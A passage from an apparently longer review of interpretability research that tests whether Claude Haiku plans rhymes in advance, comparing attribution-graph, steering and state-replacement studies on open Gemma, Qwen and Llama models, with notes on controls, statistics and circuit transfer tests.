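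2. **Compare the overlap between conditions with that baseline, and with the overlap expected by chance.** If two templates differ no more than two samples of one template, the graphs give no reason to suspect a second mechanism. If they differ more, the next check has to show whether it matters. Researchers should fix the rule for matching features before they look at the results.

3. **Test transfer in both directions.** For feature graphs, this means keeping the features found on prompts A active on prompts B, at the corresponding tokens, and replacing the activations of the rest. It is important to replace everything else. When Bayat Makou and colleagues let each selected component keep all its outgoing connections instead of only the selected edges, the accuracy of the core rose by between 0.22 and 0.85, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. Leaving the error nodes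 at their recorded values could have the same effect in an attribution graph. If transfer fails only one way, enlarging the weaker circuit and testing it again can show whether it was merely pruned too far.

4. **Run the same test on prompts that are known to use different mechanisms.** A pair like addition and entity binding would do, or a small model trained to use two routes. If the test reports good transfer there as well, good transfer between the prompts of interest means nothing.

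Transfer scores for single prompts can mislead when the model's own effect is small, because faithfulness divides by the size of that effect. A circuit that misses by 0.05 has an error of 10% if the full effect is 0.5, but 500% if the full effect is 0.01. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores in their data came mostly from prompts on which the model hardly showed the behaviour. Scores for a whole set of prompts are more reliable, provided that a few such prompts do not dominate the average.

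For Haiku's two refusals, the baseline would come from graphs of several plainly worded requests about different weapons. The researchers would suppress the features from those graphs on the disguised request, suppress the features from the disguised request on the plain ones, and record how often Haiku still refuses. The control could be Haiku's refusal to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person, because that refusal is triggered by an unfamiliar name and not by harm. Features that trigger the refusal of a bomb request should have little effect on that answer. If suppressing them also stops Haiku from declining the Batkin question, they probably belong to a later step that all refusals share, and the researchers can't use them to tell whether the two bomb requests reach that step by the same route.

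## Planning in rhyme: testing one couplet's explanation on other poems and models

Other researchers have tested the claim that Haiku plans its rhymes, and they have tested it more thoroughly than any other general claim that began with a Haiku graph. Five later studies looked for the same behaviour in open models, mostly with more poems and controls than the original work. Their results disagree in places, partly because the studies don't all define planning the same way.

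### One couplet in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could do this in two ways. It could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

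When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features on the newline token, the line break before Haiku has written any of the second line. Features on the "it" of "grab it" activate features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then feed into features at the end of the second line that promote the word. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining only at the last moment.

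To test whether the model plans its rhyme in advance, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word of the line changed only when they did this at the newline before it. Several words separate that newline from the last word, so the result cannot be explained by the injected feature directly making "green" more likely as the next word.

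The newline features also influence the words between the newline and the rhyme. In a second graph, traced from "like", the same "rabbit" features activate features that fire just before comparisons such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues sampled the whole second line 500 times per experiment and found that its structure changed to suit the ending they had injected.

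This is strong evidence that, on at least this couplet, Haiku represents the last word in advance, and that this representation affects both the ending and the words leading up to it.

### Half of the poems and 70% of the injections

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. This detection rate describes what Haiku does without intervention. They don't report the number of poems, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the rate. The poems without such features also leave the frequency of planning uncertain, as unreadable graphs do.

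The other figure is a success rate for steering. They took 25 random poems, injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and report that Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It is unclear what counts as a case, because 70% of 25 poems is 17.5. If each poem received each word in turn, there were 35 successes in 50 cases, and the 95% interval is about 56% to 81%. But two injections into one poem are not independent. If the figure is instead an average over 25 poems, the interval is roughly 50% to 84%, which is probably the safer one to use.

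The scoring is also a little unclear, since one line listed as a success under the "rabbit" injection ends with "a timid hare" rather than "rabbit".

Neither interval measures how often Haiku plans without an injection. An injection can work on a poem where Haiku would otherwise have improvised, just as a strong enough "California" injection can produce "Sacramento" in a model that normally takes a shortcut. It can also work when the result doesn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The 70% result shows that later parts of the model can use a word placed at the newline, which makes the newline a plausible place for a plan.

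### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the intuition behind the couplet into two conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It is engaging in what they call latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept t that

1. causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes it to output a context that makes t fit (backward planning).

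They illustrate the second condition with a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin", which is forward planning. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the Austin representation probably didn't cause the model to say "is", and there is no backward planning.

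The conditions rule out a common kind of evidence, in which researchers train a probe to predict a model's later words from its current internal state. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen also tried the test on models asked to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, training probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For some models the probes did fairly well. But when the researchers replaced the model's entire internal state at that token with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The probes' predictions were therefore based on information that had little effect on the model's choice of animal.

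*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition that a program can largely check. A feature counts as planning for a later word if its output pushes toward that word and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word from the text.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B finished the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. The features behind "habit" fell into two groups, one for sounds and one for compulsion (as in "had to grab"). Those that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this improvised route in Haiku.

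This is one poem in one small model, so it supports a negative claim no better than one graph supports a positive one. More informatively, the same model seemed to plan in some programming tasks and improvised in others. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry. Before writing a comma, it already had a feature that promoted the "1" needed later to pick out that element. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed. Whether a model plans therefore depends on the task, and how often it plans poems would be little evidence of how often it plans code.

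### Qwen-3: choosing an article and finishing a couplet

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a short task and a longer one. In the short task, described earlier, the model chooses between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle ones got some of the "an" examples right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

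The small models could find the answer but failed at the backward step, which is using that answer to choose the word before it. In a parallel task with "is" and "are", they worked out how many animals remained but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Two controls make the result on articles more convincing. Boosting the planning features improved the models' choices, but boosting randomly chosen active features did not. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so that the planning features could only affect the output directly, the effect became much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore work largely by activating other features that promote "an". If the effect came only from a similarity between "accountant" and "an" in the model's vocabulary, it would not depend on these other features.

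In this task, the model only has to plan one word ahead. Couplets require planning further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen tested them with 985 opening lines about 43 topics. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 write the lines so that the models would not have memorized the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a true rhyme, or about 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme.

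They then drew attribution graphs from the rhyming word, for up to 100 successful couplets per model. The larger models' graphs mostly show the same sequence. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active. The sound features then become active in the second line too and stay active until the model outputs a rhyming word.

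Perturbations support this account. Suppressing the features for the approaching end of the line made the models above 0.6 billion parameters rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. Switching those features on too early made the rhyme come more than two tokens early, and sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The sound features at the end of the first line were the best candidates for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied their activations by −3 and added the sound features of another couplet at 7 times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable result compared with a normal rate of about 60%. This meets the first condition.

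The second condition is harder to test, because almost any line can end in many words. For each couplet, they had two versions of the second line, one written normally and one under steering toward the new rhyme. They cut the last word off both and had the model supply it again, with steering still on. If the steered line had been building up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from it than from the normal line, but it was about equally likely to do so from either. Steering had changed the words before the ending, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did, but the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely.

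Something like planning did appear over shorter distances. In a minority of the couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active shortly before the model wrote that word, as in the phrase "in the night". Injecting such features into ordinary stories sometimes led the model to write phrases that suited the feature's word, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word, kept the text coherent and adapted the context to the word.

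They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their largest model. They also suspect that models gain planning abilities piecemeal as they get larger, with a separate mechanism for each common case. If that is right, a graph that shows planning of articles is weak evidence about planning of rhymes, even in the same model.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They tested 23 versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they collected 105 opening lines, 85 to build the method and 20 to test it. They then computed a steering vector for each pair of families:

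s = 1.5 × (average state on lines ending in the target rhyme − average state on lines ending in the original rhyme)

The states come from one layer and one token position. Adding s only there should make the model's second line end in the target rhyme instead of rhyming with the first line.

This worked in every model at the last word of the first line. Most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, although the reported figures use the layer and position that worked best for each pair.

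Maar and colleagues also tested backward planning by removing a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asking the model to complete the second line. One such line is "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". Without the first line, the prompt contains no rhyme to match, but all the models still supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme, the models completed the resulting lines with the new rhyme about as reliably as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

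This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found that steered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. Part of the reason is that they kept the first line in place and continued steering, and either could influence the last word strongly enough to hide a modest effect of the words in between. The test by Maar and colleagues keeps only those words, so it can detect weaker preparation. It also counts preparation in full even when it begins only a word or two before the end. Under steering toward "-ight", for example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light", where "golden" alone makes "light" much more likely.

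A closer look at Gemma 2 9B fits that reading. On four couplets, the researchers copied the outputs of two attention heads from a steered run into an unsteered one, and this recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's preference between two continuations. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they contribute significantly at only a few positions, usually late in the line. So both studies may show that open models prepare for a rhyme over a short phrase. Neither found clear evidence that these models write a whole line toward one chosen word, as Haiku seemed to.

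Steering at the last word of the first line has a further problem, because that word's sound determines which rhymes are allowed. Changing the model's representation of the sound may be like changing the word itself, and the model would then rhyme with the new sound even if it didn't choose the second line's last word until it got there. A better test of planning is to change which word the model picks among words that all rhyme.

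In a small experiment of this kind, Maar and colleagues steered the newline after a line ending in "tight" to make the next line end in "night" or "light". This shifted the share of lines with the chosen ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Their other attempts at steering single words also had weak effects, and they suggest that planning for particular words may appear only in larger models. The evidence from Haiku also concerns a choice between rhyming words, since "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it".

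### Readable at the newline, but rarely used

Steering at the newline had a marked effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether rhyme information is present at the newline and whether the model uses it.

To test whether a model's state at the newline holds information about the coming rhyme, the researchers had Claude write 1,200 couplets and let each model write its own second lines. They trained probes on that state to predict the word that would end the second line, and compared these with probes on the first token of that line. In Gemma 3, the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen 3 and Llama 3, only the largest models had a gap clearly above zero. So the newline seems to hold more information about the coming rhyme in larger models.

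To test whether the model uses the newline's state to choose a rhyme, the researchers replaced that state with the one from a prompt whose first line ended on a different sound. In one pair of prompts, the only difference was whether the first line ended with "fright" or "fear". They used five such pairs, with 20 sampled lines each, and tried the replacement at every layer of every model.

Only Gemma 3 27B reacted strongly. At the best layer, 63% of its lines took the rhyme of the other prompt, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the results for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Replacing the state at every layer at once gave a similar picture:

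| Model | Rhyme changed by replacing the last word's state | Rhyme changed by replacing the newline's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the last word's state in the early layers changes the rhyme. This stops working around layer 30, where replacing the newline's state begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that carry rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Changing only what those heads carried changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about nine-tenths of the rate for replacing the newline's whole state. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

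The other models seem to go back to the first line's last word whenever they need the rhyme. Probes can read information at these models' newlines, but it may be there only because the newline attends to the word before it, and later steps appear not to use it. Hanna and Ameisen also found, with animals, that information could be read from a model that did not use it.

The experiment's design limits the comparison with Haiku. The prompts already included the first few words of the second line, so the experiment tests whether the newline controls the rhyme but can't show that a plan shapes the line from its start. It also tests for a rhyme, which is less specific than a particular word. In one of the redirected lines, some laughing children "all became a toy", which rhymes but hardly looks like an ending the model had planned. Even so, Gemma 3 27B is the closest match to Haiku among the open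 models in these studies.

### Taking the claim about Haiku apart

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) adapted the original steering experiment to small open models, first dividing the claim into three parts that could fail separately: steering works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. If only the first part holds, the model may still be improvising, because the position could be next to the final word, where steering would push that word directly.

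Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In every combination, steering worked at one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. Steering at the newlines had no effect on the rhyme. In a reanalysis of 444 earlier experiments, all 247 with a detectable effect also had their peak at the last token.

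A count of every active feature also showed no evidence of planning. Features that point toward the coming rhyme were no more common at the newlines than in the middle of the lines.

Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran a second version in which the prompt ended at the newline after the third line and the model wrote the whole fourth line. That gave 36 runs and 8,640 sampled lines. Steering at the newline strongly affected the first word of the line rather than the rhyme. With one of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders and the injected word "around", 703 of 720 lines began with "around", compared with none without steering. Lines such as "Around the beach he soon found out" still ended on the poem's own rhyme with "about".

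A careless count would have missed this. Jacopin had specified in advance that a line would count as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected rhyme group. By that rule, steering seemed to help slightly:

| Lines out of 720 | No steering | Steering at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Injected word opens the line | 0 | 703 |
| Last word belongs to the injected rhyme group | 21 | 38 |
| The same, in lines that don't contain the injected word | 17 | 0 |

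The apparent gain comes from lines that contain the injected word, such as lines that both open and end with "around". Jacopin acknowledges choosing the stricter counts after seeing the data, but no way of counting shows convincing redirection. The other three model and transcoder pairs had at most four redirected lines each under steering. The samples rule out redirection rates above roughly 1% to 6%, depending on the pair, compared with Haiku's 70%.

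These results all depend on choosing the right features. The last experiment avoids this problem by replacing the newline's entire state in Gemma 2 2B, much as Ma and Rui did, with the state from a poem that differs only in the third line's last word. Replacing the state at every layer at once changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two newline states did differ, so the newline carries some information about how the third line ended, but the model doesn't use it for the rhyme. This test was possible only on Gemma because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on poems of this form.

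### Random features and steering strength

Any strong intervention on a model changes something, so these experiments need to show that other interventions of the same size don't have the same effect. In three of the model and transcoder pairs, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features and ten random directions. In 25 of 30 draws, the random features also had their largest effect at the last token, where each promoted its own top word. The peak therefore reflects where steering generally has the most effect, and is not evidence for or against planning.

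The size of the effect depends on the feature. In Gemma, the chosen feature raised the probability of its word to 0.48, while the best random feature reached about 0.000004 for its own word. In Llama, the figures were 0.85 and 0.003. In Qwen, the chosen feature beat the best random one by only a factor of four, which Jacopin doesn't count as a success. Running the procedure on a Gemma model with random weights, or with its trained weights shuffled, produced no comparable effect.

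This helps with one worry about Haiku, that the result could reflect greater leverage at positions near the rhyme. Injection worked at the newline and had no effect at positions closer to the rhyme, which is the opposite of what a general leverage effect predicts. But Lindsey and colleagues don't report injecting random features at the newline across the 25 poems, so the 70% has no baseline.

As checks on replacing whole states, Ma and Rui substituted a state of all zeros and, separately, one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither moved the rhyme toward the target. They made both substitutions at the last word of the first line, so the checks don't directly cover the newline result in Gemma 3 27B.

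Steering strength is a bigger problem for comparisons between studies. Jacopin tried eight strengths and found that the best one ranged from 1 in one Qwen pair to 25 in Gemma and Llama. A researcher who used one strength for every model would have misjudged most of them. Jacopin also points out that the published work on Haiku does not give a numerical strength for this experiment.

The choice of feature matters even more. In one Qwen pair, switching to the feature most similar to the target word raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. The word's probability was still only 0.009, so the model would almost never have said it. Ratios like these can be large when the baseline is close to zero, so the probability itself is safer to report.

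Steering vectors have the same problem. Jacopin reran the method of Maar and colleagues on three models and found vector lengths of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying every vector by 1.5 may be a weak intervention in one model and a strong one in another, so it is risky to rank the 23 models by how well they respond.

### Why Haiku and the open models might differ

The obvious explanation is model size. Jacopin assumes Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the small models in that study, though Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size across the Qwen-3 models, and Ma and Rui found the newline effect in the largest Gemma 3 model but not the smaller ones.

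Size can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the newline's state has almost no effect in Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 3 32B, but steering there does have an effect in Gemma 2 9B, which is far smaller. Something about how developers built or trained each family must matter too, and nobody has identified it. Tokenization doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemma 3's tokenizer separates the comma at the end of a line from the newline, while Qwen's and Llama's merge the two, but the smaller Gemma 3 models have the same tokenizer and show no effect.

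Gaps in the transcoder could hide a plan from any method that works through features. Lindsey and colleagues give this as one of two explanations for finding planned words in only half the poems. It might also explain some of the failures in open models, whose transcoders are much smaller than the one for Haiku. In Jacopin's comparison, the effect of steering varied by more than six orders of magnitude, depending more on the transcoder than on the model. But poor transcoders can't explain why replacing whole states, which doesn't involve a transcoder, also finds nothing at the newline in most models.

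The way researchers find features could also affect the results. Lindsey and colleagues worked backward from a word Haiku produced to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin had no graphs for the small models, so he searched for features whose outputs promote rhyming words. That search favours features that make the model say a word immediately, which could explain why injecting them at the newline changed the next word and not the rhyme. But Hanna and Ameisen traced graphs backward from rhyming words in larger Qwen models, and in most couplets they still found only sound features at the end of the first line and that the model selected the rhyming word late. The search method could therefore explain some of the negative results but not the general pattern.

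The remaining explanation is that most of these models do not plan their rhymes the way Haiku does. They keep the sound of the first line available and look it up when the second line is about to end, perhaps preparing for the chosen word over a short phrase. This explains nearly all the evidence, including the success of steering at the last word of the first line, without requiring a plan at the newline.

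### What outsiders can learn about Haiku

All the direct evidence about Haiku comes from Lindsey and colleagues. Anthropic has released neither the model's weights nor its transcoder, so Maar and colleagues describe the findings as impossible to reproduce independently, and Jacopin states that the results on small models provide no evidence about Haiku itself. Even if every open model had failed every test, that would not have ruled out planning in Haiku.

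The open models provide less direct evidence for the claim. Gemma 3 27B moves rhyme information to the newline and uses it from there, which makes the account of Haiku more plausible. Results from the other models show that language models don't generally do this, so the couplet can't support a claim about untested models.

Outsiders could still learn something from Haiku's text alone, because the test in which Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word needs no access to a model's internals. Someone could collect several hundred of Haiku's couplets, cut off the last word, then the last three, then the last five, and see how often another model recovers the original rhyme. If it could still do so with most of the line missing, Haiku would seem to start preparing for the rhyme early. But this wouldn't show where in the model the plan is, or whether Haiku settles on a word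 or only on a sound.

The most helpful experiment would be to replace the newline's whole state in Haiku on the poems where the graphs showed no planned words. Jacopin and Ma and Rui did this kind of replacement in open models, but only Anthropic can do it in Haiku. If the endings changed, the transcoder probably failed to capture the plan. If they didn't, Haiku was probably improvising on those poems, or at least was not using the newline.
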